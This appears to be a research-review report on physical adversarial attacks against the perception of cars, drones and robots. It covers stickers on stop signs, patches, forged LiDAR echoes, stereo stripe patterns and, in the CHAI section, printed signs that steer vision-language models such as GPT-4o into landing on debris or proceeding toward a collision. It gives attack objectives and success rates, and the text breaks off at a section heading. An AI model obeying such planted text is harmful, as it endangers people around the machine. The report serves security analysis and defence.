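# Physical adversarial attacks on safety-critical machines: how strong the risk argument is, and what certified robustness can prove

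## The risk argument and the terms it uses

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, a scene or the signal reaching a sensor, made to cause an error in the software that interprets the signal. This report covers attacks on cars, drones, aircraft and robots. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems, meaning machines whose software reads sensors and moves something in the physical world. Researchers have built such attacks since about 2016. According to a widely repeated argument, the attacks endanger machines already in use, and only defences backed by a mathematical proof should be trusted. Each step of that argument is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if all of them are true.

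### A stop sign, from camera to brakes

The standard example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed a sticker pattern that led an image classifier to label the sign "Speed Limit 45", although a human driver still reads it as "STOP". They made the stickers look like graffiti, which most people expect on road signs and ignore.

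Suppose a self-driving car approaches that sign at 30 miles per hour. Its camera captures the scene as a grid of pixels many times a second. Each frame goes to a perception model, a machine-learning program that turns data from cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) into objects, signs and distances. For a camera frame, the output is typically a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. If the stickers work, the model labels the stop sign as a speed limit sign or doesn't detect it at all.

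One bad frame rarely matters, because a tracking program joins the detections from successive frames into lasting objects and keeps an object on its list for a short while when the detector misses it. Sensor fusion then combines the camera's results with those of other sensors. This is a strong check for a stopped lorry, because LiDAR and radar register a solid body whatever its paint, but it helps less with a sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues) describes cameras as the sensors for colour and LiDAR as the sensor for spatial layout, so a LiDAR scan will show a plate on a pole but little of what is written on it. If a stored map marks a stop line at the junction, the car can stop without recognising the sign. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), states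 that a missed sign leads to a traffic violation only in some scenarios, and only where the car has no map data to fall back on.

The planner takes the list of objects, the car's position and a prediction of what other road users will do, and selects an action, such as stopping at the line or driving on. A controller converts that action into brake, throttle and steering commands. When the car carries them out, its movement changes the next camera frame. Engineers call this a closed loop, and because of it, a list of misread photographs is a poor guide to what a car will do.

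A car can still stop for a stop sign if its tracker has registered the sign by the time the car reaches braking distance, no matter how many detection errors occurred in earlier frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts that distance at around 15 metres for a car at 30 miles per hour.

Not every machine has this chain in full. *SoK* (2022), a review of the security of driving software by Shen, Wang and colleagues, found separate modules in nearly all industry-grade systems. It found "end-to-end" networks, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one learned model, only in demonstrations. Attack research has since taken up the end-to-end design too, and *AD²* (2026) tests such agents in a driving simulator. Drones and ground robots share the modular layout, according to Zhang and colleagues, but self-driving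 cars add object tracking and motion prediction and rely more heavily on fusion. A drone depends instead on fast readings from its motion sensors. PX4, an open-source autopilot, runs its low-level control loop at up to 400 cycles a second. A drone may therefore lack the tracker in which an error would die out in a car, and results about stop signs do not carry over from cars to drones without further testing.

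### Physical, digital and signal-only attacks

In the general sense, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Given a model *f* and an original image *x*, the attacker looks for an alteration δ, usually a small one, such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*). In a targeted attack, the output must also equal a label the attacker chose, such as "Speed Limit 45".

A digital attack edits *x* itself, the numbers in the image file or in memory, after the camera has recorded the image. Anyone who can do that inside a moving car already controls part of its computer and has simpler ways to cause a crash. A physical attack changes something in the physical world before the camera records it. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) call physical attacks more realistic because the attacker needs access only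 to the machine's surroundings, not its data.

A physical attack is also harder than a digital one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that the alteration has to survive the lens, the image sensor and changes in distance, angle and light. Eykholt and colleagues also note that a camera may not pick up a very faint pattern, that printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and that an attacker cannot alter the changing background behind a road sign.

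Most physical attacks on cameras use a patch, which is a bounded region, such as a sticker, where the attacker controls every pixel but cannot change any pixel outside it. If *x* is the original image, *m* is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and *p* is the attacker's pattern, the attacked image is (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*, multiplied pixel by pixel. Research on digital attacks mostly studies changes that can affect every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. A defence that withstands one kind of attack does not necessarily withstand the other. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which made patches a research subject of their own, includes this warning.

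Signal-only attacks feed a machine false measurements and don't depend on a learned model making an error. In GPS spoofing, forged satellite signals lead a receiver to compute a false position even though its arithmetic is correct. Jamming hides a radar's echoes in noise. Sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency makes it report a rotation that is not happening. One way to distinguish these attacks from those that fool a learned model is to ask whether a flawless interpreter of the same data would get the answer right. It would still recognize the stickered stop sign, but it would not find the true position from a consistent set of forged satellite signals alone.

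LiDAR spoofing can be either kind of attack. An attacker fires timed laser pulses that the sensor records as points in space. Enough false points in the shape of a car would mislead any algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that need only a few, placed to exploit a weakness in a learned detector. The distinction matters for weighing evidence. A documented case of GPS spoofing is not evidence about whether stickers can fool a camera system, and a proof about a perception model does not cover a forged position.

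### Attackers, success and defence

A hiding attack makes a system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists traffic violations, speeding and sudden emergency braking among the possible consequences of these attacks.

A threat model states the limits on what an attacker knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, including its structure and learned parameters, and can calculate which change to the image will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the internals and usually uses a transfer attack, building the pattern on their own model and using it against the target in the hope that both models share a weakness. Guesmi and colleagues classify transfer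 attacks separately as "grey-box", while Wang and colleagues, who study commercial cars, classify them as black-box. "Black-box" is the clearer term because the attacker never has access to the target's internals.

"Success" also has two meanings. Model-level success means that the perception model makes an error on an image, and researchers usually report it as a percentage of frames. System-level success means that the whole machine behaves wrongly, for example when the car crosses the line or brakes for no reason.

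A high success rate per frame does not by itself show that an attack would hide a stop sign until it is too late for a car to stop. As a rough example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres a second), its detector can first make out the sign at 30 metres, and it needs 15 metres to stop. It then has about 1.1 seconds to detect the sign, or some 33 frames at 30 frames a second. An attack that hid the sign in 90 per cent of frames, each independently of the others, would hide it in all 33 about 3 per cent of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because real frames are not independent (a pattern that works at 20 metres probably works at 19 too) and most trackers need more than one detection before they accept an object.

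Defences are supported by either testing or proof. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks tried against it. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated threat model can alter the output of a model *f* for a given input *x*. If *S*(*x*) is the set of all versions of *x* that the threat model allows, the proof establishes that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*), including versions nobody has tried. Each proof covers one input and can hold even if the model gets that input wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. Whether certified accuracy belongs in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, is a separate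 question.

### Where the argument came from

Early work on adversarial examples assumed that the attacker could feed a digital file directly to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that many still fooled the classifier. The same year, Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on glasses frames to defeat face recognition. The adversarial patch and the stop sign altered with stickers followed in 2017.

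In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car approaches a sign from changing distances and angles, and that the printed attacks of the time failed across most of them. Unless someone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, they wrote, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact". Eykholt and colleagues addressed the same problem by optimising one pattern against many views at once, but their target was a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the scene. Shen and colleagues count the sceptical paper among early beliefs that later work overturned, since two papers in 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on detectors. By the end of 2021, Shen and colleagues had collected 53 papers on the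 security of driving software that dealt with realistic conditions; 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented new defences.

Eykholt and colleagues also gave the argument its characteristic threat model, in which an attacker might have no control over a vehicle's systems but still be able to modify the objects the vehicle relies on.

### The six premises

In its usual short form the argument runs from a fooled network to a crash in a single step. Guesmi and colleagues, for example, ask the reader to imagine an autonomous vehicle that fails to recognise a stop sign and causes a disastrous collision. Written out, it has six premises:

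1. Physical changes can fool perception models.
2. Such attacks work on products that the attacker cannot inspect.
3. The error survives the rest of the machine and changes its behaviour.
4. Someone will attempt an attack.
5. The harm is serious.
6. Defences without proof keep breaking, so safety-critical machines need defences with proof.

Premises 1 to 5 establish a danger only if they all hold for the same attack on the same machine. A white-box attack on a research model, a transfer attack on one commercial car and a simulated crash with a third piece of software do not together demonstrate a threat to any of the three. Premise 6 concerns the remedy, and someone could accept the danger but reject this premise on the grounds that a map or a second sensor protects the car well enough.

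Laboratory and roadside experiments on models test premise 1. Researchers print a pattern, photograph it or drive past it, and count the model's errors. The premise says only that physical changes *can* fool a model, so one well-documented success establishes it. A failed attack is weaker evidence against the premise, because a better attack might succeed. Kurakin and colleagues described their own success rate as a lower bound because their method did not account for the camera. Such experiments cannot show how often attacks would succeed on other models, in other weather or on other roads.

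Researchers have disagreed about the premise about closed products from the start. Eykholt and colleagues justified white-box experiments partly by supposing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and obtain a close copy of its model. Seven years later, Wang and colleagues argued that commercial sign-recognition software is closed and that no effective general method for reverse-engineering it exists. The direct evidence comes from tests on cars that anyone can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, and larger trials have followed. Such a test shows what happens with one vehicle, one software version and one type of sign. It seldom reveals why an attack failed, and a software update may change the result. Transfer between two research models is weaker evidence, because applying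 it to a commercial car means guessing how closely the manufacturer's model resembles either one.

To learn whether an error affects the machine's behaviour, researchers have to run the whole system, in a closed-loop simulation or on a vehicle, and few have done so. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (the estimate of the machine's own position) and found that only 4 had been evaluated with sensor fusion in place. In 2026, *AD²* still described closed-loop evaluation as rare in attack research. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for such tests on physical hardware, noting that attacks that fool a model more than 70 per cent of the time can leave the car's driving unaffected.

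Researchers can simulate hundreds of crashes without risk and trace an error to the module that stopped it or let it through. However, the simulated system may not closely resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. One published attack turns small errors about a parked car into a false prediction that the car will move. Apollo does not predict the movement of stationary objects, so the attack would have no prediction to corrupt.

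Experiments cannot show that someone will attempt an attack. The evidence for that premise comes from incident records, prosecutions and what is known of attackers' motives. The premise is more plausible if attacks take little effort, and Brown and colleagues observed that one person can design a patch and put it online for others to print, without knowing what scene it will end up in. However, attackers may prefer cruder methods, since a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can unscrew it. An absence of recorded incidents is hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody has tried or that investigators mistook the stickers for graffiti.

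How serious the harm is depends on the machine, its degree of automation and the situation. Shen and colleagues distinguish safety hazards, traffic violations and loss of mobility, such as when a car stays stopped for an obstacle that does not exist. A missed stop sign leads to a collision only if something is crossing. Wang and colleagues note that 25 mph signs usually stand in residential or school districts, where children may be in the street. At Level 2 of the industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5, the software steers and brakes but the driver must watch and be ready to take over; a Level 4 robotaxi has nobody in that role. Crash data and simulations with other traffic can show how bad an outcome is once the machine has gone wrong, but not how often an attack will cause it.

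The last premise combines a historical claim with a practical one. Adaptive attacks have defeated earlier published defences, and this history supports the inference that the next empirical defence will probably fail too. *AD²* illustrates why that inference is tempting. Its attack detector performed well in simulation, but only against attackers who did not know it was there; the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work and argues that they would be difficult to carry out. Still, a defence that fails in a laboratory will not necessarily fail on a road, and one that makes attacks harder may be worth having even if a well-informed attacker can beat it.

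The practical claim, that machines therefore need proof, also requires a proof whose threat model matches what an attacker can do. A valid proof shows that no attack within that model can succeed on the input concerned, which no number of failed attacks can show. But a proof about small changes spread over an image does not cover a sticker, and a proof about stickers of a given size does not cover larger ones.

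## Experiments on perception models and sensors

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed images and showed that physical changes can fool a perception model. Later experiments are more useful because they test how large the change must be, how much the attacker must know about the model, and which sensors are vulnerable. In most of them, researchers express the error they want as a number, then have a computer search for a pattern that produces the error across the range of views a camera is likely to get.

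### How a computer finds the pattern

An attack on a single digital image *x* searches for a small alteration δ that makes the model *f* give the image the attacker's target label *t*. The search minimises λ‖δ‖ + *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration and the loss *J* is small when the model gives the altered image the label *t*. The constant λ sets how heavily a large alteration counts against the attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internals to calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the loss. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this step many times.

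A pattern made for one image tends to stop working when the camera moves, as Lu and colleagues found with printed road signs. To solve this, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced Expectation Over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The method minimises the average loss over a distribution of views rather than the loss for one view. They used it to make the first 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints.

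Eykholt and colleagues adapted the idea to road signs. Their search looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖*M*·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·δ)), *t*)

The first term keeps the pattern small or faint, and its mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign.

NPS is the "non-printability score", which Sharif and colleagues devised for their glasses frames. For each colour in the pattern, the computer multiplies its distances from all the colours a printer can produce, then adds up the products. A printable colour scores zero, so the search tends towards printable colours.

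Each *xᵢ* is a different picture of the sign. Some are photographs taken from various distances and angles and in various light, and others are copies that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. The function *Tᵢ* rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in picture *i*. Because the score is an average, a pattern scores well only if it works in most of the pictures, so it can work on a physical sign.

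The position of the stickers also matters, so Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign to find the areas the classifier depended on most, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. They then placed the mask over those areas and searched again.

Brown and colleagues point out that a patch meant to work anywhere in any scene has to be far larger than a change made for one known image. They contrast their patches with an attack that fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32-pixel images by altering a single pixel. Averaging also makes a pattern robust only to the conditions in the sample. If nobody photographed the sign in rain or at dusk, the formula gives no reason to expect the attack to work in those conditions.

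### Stickers and patches in 2017

Eykholt and colleagues trained two road-sign classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of their internals. One recognised 17 types of American sign and classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. The other, trained on German signs, scored 95.7 per cent. The team had no German stop signs to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the second classifier's data with American ones.

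The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The first classifier classified a stop sign covered by a full-size altered poster as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 positions. Abstract black and white stickers on a real sign also worked in all 15. Stickers shaped like "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti worked in 10, and four of the five failures came at 5 feet. Against the second classifier, abstract stickers worked in 12 positions. Some successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37 per cent and "Stop" 31 per cent.

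For the field test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away, on a straight track at no more than 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. The poster worked in all of these frames and the stickers in 84.8 per cent. Against the second classifier, the stickers worked in 87.5 per cent of frames.

The field test is more informative than the stationary one, because the stationary photographs were all taken within about 12 metres of the sign, and a car at 30 miles per hour needs around 15 metres to stop. In both tests, however, the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the target label 70 per cent of the time on the first classifier and 60 per cent on the second. An attacker may not need the target label, though,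 and the classifiers still failed to output "Stop" in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively.

Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be small or tied to a particular object. They searched for a patch that maximises the average log-probability of a target label over random background images and random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. In one test, a classifier labelled a scene with a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they placed a sticker targeted at the label "toaster" beside the banana, the classifier's output changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. They argue that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a detector, which lists objects separately, to report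 a toaster where the patch was and label the rest of the picture as before. A patch meant to hide a pedestrian from a detector therefore needs a different objective from one meant to change a classifier's label.

They also ran an early test of transfer, building a patch on four well-known classifiers and trying it on a fifth not used in its design. They pasted the patch digitally into 400 random images at each of several sizes. It worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, though it had to cover more of the image than a patch made with knowledge of the target. The printed patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

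### Forged LiDAR echoes

An attacker can forge a point in a LiDAR's data by sending a laser pulse that arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo of its own pulse. The attacker's light detector picks up the LiDAR's pulse, and after a set delay the attacker's laser fires back. The sensor cannot tell this pulse from an echo, so it records a point where nothing exists. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and an echo covers the distance twice, so each extra nanosecond of delay moves the false point about 15 centimetres further away. A LiDAR also fires its beams in a fixed order, so a delay of a few millionths of a second moves the point to another beam and changes its height or direction.

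Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, asked whether forged LiDAR points could make a car detect an obstacle that wasn't there. Earlier researchers had forged up to 10 points in a line. Cao and colleagues used a faster laser and a lens to produce about 100, about 60 of them stable, all within 8 degrees of the sensor's field of view.

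The researchers first tried attacks that were not tailored to the perception model. They added recorded false points to real LiDAR data, placing them in 100 directions around the car and then arranging them in 100 random shapes. The perception software of Baidu's Apollo system did not report an obstacle in any trial. The false points formed only a small cluster, whereas a real car a few metres ahead covers a much wider angle and can return as many as a thousand points.

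The team then used a search like the one for stickers, with full knowledge of the model. They could only rotate the cluster around the sensor, move it nearer or further away, and stretch its height. Apollo divides the ground around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. For each cell, it estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle and a confidence score. The search looked for an arrangement that raised the product of these two values at a chosen spot just ahead of the car.

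An ordinary search often got stuck on a mediocre arrangement of forged points and succeeded in 18.9 per cent of cases on average. Starting the search from many positions raised the average to 43.3 per cent, and to about 75 per cent for attackers who could forge 60 points. Apollo classified all these phantom obstacles as vehicles.

Part of the weakness lay outside the learned model. Apollo registered one phantom built from 20 forged points as an object with 283 points, because it counted reflections from the road surface as part of the object. The software flattens the three-dimensional points into a grid, losing much of the information about height, before the neural network receives them. A different design might not make this mistake. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), which studied a later version of Apollo, notes that Cao and colleagues wrote their objective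 specifically for Apollo 2.5.

The 75 per cent figure also comes from combining two separate experiments. The team fired the laser at a stationary sensor indoors, then merged the resulting points by computer with 300 frames from a single 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California. Within that recording, the attack was fairly tolerant of movement. A pattern of 60 points designed for one frame still worked more than 75 per cent of the time over the next 15 frames, or about a second and a half. When the researchers fed successful frames to Apollo's planner, it cut the car's speed from 43 kilometres an hour to zero within a second, but they used a replay tool that does not simulate vehicle physics.

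Cao and colleagues say the main thing they could not demonstrate was aiming a laser at the sensor of a moving car. They attacked only the LiDAR and expected a system that also checks cameras and radar to take considerably more effort to fool.

### Signs and detectors in 2025 and 2026

More recent sign attacks are designed to look natural and to work on models the attacker has not seen. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an appearing attack called DiffSign. The attacker puts up a picture that people take for a logo or graffiti but that a detector reports as a stop or speed limit sign, and does not alter any real signs. The picture could be displayed on a billboard or the back of a van.

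The researchers make the picture with a text-to-image diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image step by step to match a written description. They steer these steps to raise a detector's confidence in the target sign while keeping the image's style innocent. The method still averages over views, but Ma and colleagues found that it needed fewer rounds of averaging than older attacks do. They suggest that attacks which adjust individual pixels overfit the model they were built on, which makes them weaker against the closed software in commercial cars.

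DiffSign succeeded in 83.3 per cent of physical tests, which varied the distance, angle, lighting and type of sign. That is about 3.6 times the rate of an earlier diffusion-based attack and 4.9 times that of a pixel-based one. Ma and colleagues also report a 97 per cent success rate against the sign recognition of two production cars.

These figures depend on what counts as an attack. In a survey by the same team, 68 per cent of participants identified the earlier diffusion method's images as real traffic signs, often because the word "STOP" was still legible. A detector that reports a stop sign when shown a recognisable picture of one has not made the kind of error these experiments test for. Success also depends on the diffusion model's training data. In a version of the attack without the team's additions for controlling style, the success rate was 82.2 per cent for stop signs but 14.6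 per cent for Chinese speed limit signs, which were missing from that data.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses the older method of altering the sign itself, with patches along its edge. The researchers printed their samples on A4 paper, photographed them from several distances and angles, and cropped the photographs before classification. The attack succeeded less often as the camera moved away, which they attribute partly to the size of the prints. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide, while the stop sign Eykholt and colleagues used measured 76 centimetres, so a print that fills the sheet looks as small from 3 metres as a real sign does from about 11. This makes the result hard to translate into a distance on a road.

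In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attack detectors rather than classifiers. They optimise one patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjust the weight given to each during the search. They reason that a pattern that exploits a weakness common to both will probably work on other detectors.

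The measure of the effect is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, invents them or puts them in the wrong place. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, a third detector, SSD, scored 56.9 with a plain grey patch over each object and 32.1 with the optimised patch. The best earlier method brought the score down to 37.5. Any patch hides part of the object, so the grey patch serves as a control, and only the drop from 56.9 to 32.1 is due to the pattern.

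This is good evidence of transfer between research models, although SSD was the only one of the three detectors not used in the design. The physical evidence is weaker. Zhu and colleagues printed patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as high, but they show only example pictures and don't report the rates.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Some machines measure distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is *Z* = *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift in pixels. The calculation depends on matching the right points, but a repeating pattern creates many wrong matches that look as good as the right one.

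If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 12 centimetres apart, a surface 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match each stripe to its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 15 pixels and place the surface at 8 metres, or measure a shift of 5 pixels and place it at 24 metres.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida press release, describes a study of this weakness led by Sara Rampazzi, who also worked on the LiDAR experiments of 2019. Her team and two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and learned depth models, and found the same problem in all of them. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system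 placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small patch of the pattern in the right place could be enough. The release gives no success rates. The team is due to present the work at a computer security conference in November 2026.

The attacker here needs no access to the model and no long search, because the flaw lies in the geometry that every stereo system uses. Transfer is therefore much more plausible than for a pattern fitted to one network. Rampazzi notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so the flaw is as much a problem for ordinary safety engineering as for security. Her team developed countermeasures for both kinds of software and tried them in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test facility.

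### Printed words as commands

Some experimental drones and cars use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and outputs text. The machine's software sends the model a question, such as which rooftop is safe to land on, and acts on the answer. An attacker can try to influence the model with a written sign, because it can interpret text in pictures. A conventional detector doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't interpret the meaning of words.

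In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied how to write an effective sign. They attacked GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public parameters. They assumed an attacker who cannot see inside the target model but can send it many test queries, and who knows its task and its operator's instructions.

Without access to the target's internals, the computer cannot calculate which change would help, so it works by trial and error. A language model proposes short commands, the researchers paste each one into a set of pictures, and feedback on which commands worked improves later proposals. A second search then tries combinations of wording and colour, concentrating on those that succeed most often. The objective is the number of pictures in which the target gives the answer the attacker wants, and it plays the same role as the average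 in the sticker attack.

In the landing task, designing a sign for many pictures at once made it work better on new ones. A sign optimised for one picture succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that picture and 48 per cent on new ones. A sign optimised for the whole set succeeded 73 per cent of the time on that set and 71 per cent on new pictures.

Burbano and colleagues set three tasks. In the landing task, a sign on a crowded rooftop had to make a drone choose that rooftop over an empty one. In the tracking task, lettering on a civilian car had to make a drone mistake the car for a particular police car. In the driving task, a sign had to change a car's decision at a crossing, for instance from braking to driving on. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's target.

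| Task | GPT-4o, pictures used in the design | GPT-4o, new pictures | InternVL, pictures used in the design | InternVL, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures without a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Drone tracking | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 | 15.0 |
| Driving | 81.8 | 81.9 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 33.1 |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of 95.5 per cent for tracking, which is higher than the figure in its detailed results. The last column shows that InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new driving pictures with no sign present, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 2 per cent of driving pictures and in none of the others, so nearly all of its failures are due to the sign.

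Wording mattered more than appearance in every task. In the tracking task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 87 per cent of the time, and optimising the colours added about 5 points. Colours made the most difference in the landing task, where optimising them raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 26 to 73 per cent. Even there, optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task.

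The team also ran the landing task as a closed loop in AirSim, a drone simulator. The drone flew towards two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-strewn roof, it landed there in 92 per cent of runs. This is a system-level result, but it comes from one pair of roofs and one repeated flight path.

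Burbano and colleagues tested the attack physically with a small robot car and a second robot blocking its way. They printed the optimised signs and placed them on the second robot or beside it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases with the sign on the robot and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3 per cent without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3 and 42.1 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent without a sign. The researchers describe the attacker's aim as a collision, but they scored the models' answers to photographs from the robot car's camera.

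GPT-4o's explanations show that it read the scene correctly. In one case it identified the robot in its path, noted that moving forward could lead to a collision, and still recommended proceeding because the sign suggested it was safe. Its mistake was to treat a stranger's sign as an instruction. Training a model to ignore all writing would not be a good solution, because road workers also direct traffic with signs. Burbano and colleagues argue that the machine must judge whether an instruction suits its situation.

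It is unclear whether newer models are more or less vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new pictures to its better reading of text, which suggests that improved vision could make the problem worse. But a model with better judgement about whose instructions to follow could resist signs that GPT-4o obeyed. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

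They also tried a conventional patch on a third vision-language model, LLaVA, again in the landing task. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image raised the error rate from 0 to 10 per cent, and one covering 64 per cent raised it to 40 per cent. They concluded that meaningless patterns are a poor way to attack such models.

*PhysPatch* (2025) reports more success with patches on driving systems built around multimodal language models. Its method uses such a model to find places in a street scene where someone could physically attach a patch, then refines both the patch's shape and its pattern. In its tests, these patches consistently outperformed earlier ones. This is compatible with the weaker result from Burbano and colleagues, who used a standard patch as a baseline and had little reason to perfect it, whereas *PhysPatch* aimed to make patches effective. The weaker result is therefore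 little evidence of how well the best possible patch would work.

### Few scenes, low speeds and selected prints

A success rate of 100 per cent in 15 positions is not conclusive. Even if the positions were independent trials, a pattern with a true success rate of 82 per cent would succeed in all 15 about one time in twenty. The positions were not independent, since every photograph showed the same print on the same sign. Larger samples can have the same problem. Cao and colleagues had 300 frames, but all of them came from half a minute of driving. Burbano and colleagues designed their drone-landing signs using pictures of two buildings in one simulated city. Hundreds of pictures of one place show that an attack tolerates small changes of view, but they provide little evidence of how it would do on another street.

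Researchers also tend to test a pattern under the conditions they designed it for. If the optimisation averages over photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet and the test uses the same range, a good score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the pattern would work at other distances. *The Outline of Deception* also printed the samples that had transferred best in digital tests. This was sensible because prints take time to make, but it leaves the success rate of an average sample unknown.

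These experiments largely leave out high speeds. Eykholt and colleagues drove at 20 miles per hour or less, the LiDAR in the spoofing study was stationary, and the results for the small robot car come from photographs. At 60 miles per hour a car covers 27 metres a second, so the camera has fewer frames in which to read a sign, and vibration and motion blur may degrade a fine pattern. But they may also make an unaltered sign harder for the model to recognise, so it isn't clear whether higher speed helps or hinders the attack.

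Nearly all of these studies measure success per image. For a sign on a straight road, frames from a single approach allow a rough estimate of what a car would do. Mean average precision does not allow such an estimate, because it summarises results across thousands of unrelated photographs. A fall from 57 to 32 does not show for how many consecutive frames a detector would miss a lorry as the car approached it.

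## Tests of the whole system in simulation

Whether a stretch of missed frames leads to a missed stop depends on the software that receives the detector's output. A typical tracker lists an object once the detector has reported it in *H* consecutive frames, and deletes it once the detector has missed it in *R* consecutive frames. Autoware, an open-source driving system, sets *H* to 3 and *R* to 5, while one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, 40 frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 27 metres. A sticker that works only at close range fails against a tracker that keeps objects this long, because the sign stays on the list until the car should have stopped. Some commercial cars also keep detected signs in memory.

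The same rules can help an attacker. If a pattern has an independent 90 per cent chance of hiding a sign in each frame, the detector has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the sign in any given three consecutive frames, so Autoware's tracker may never list it. In an appearing attack, once the tracker has listed a phantom, one detection in every five frames is enough to keep it listed.

A car that is already slowing for a bend or a queue needs less distance to stop and records more frames per metre, so it may still stop in time after a late detection. A cautious planner provides this extra margin more often. Braking also makes a phantom obstacle harder to forge, because the attacker must keep it in a plausible place in front of a car that is no longer where they expected.

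### Stop signs in a simulated San Francisco

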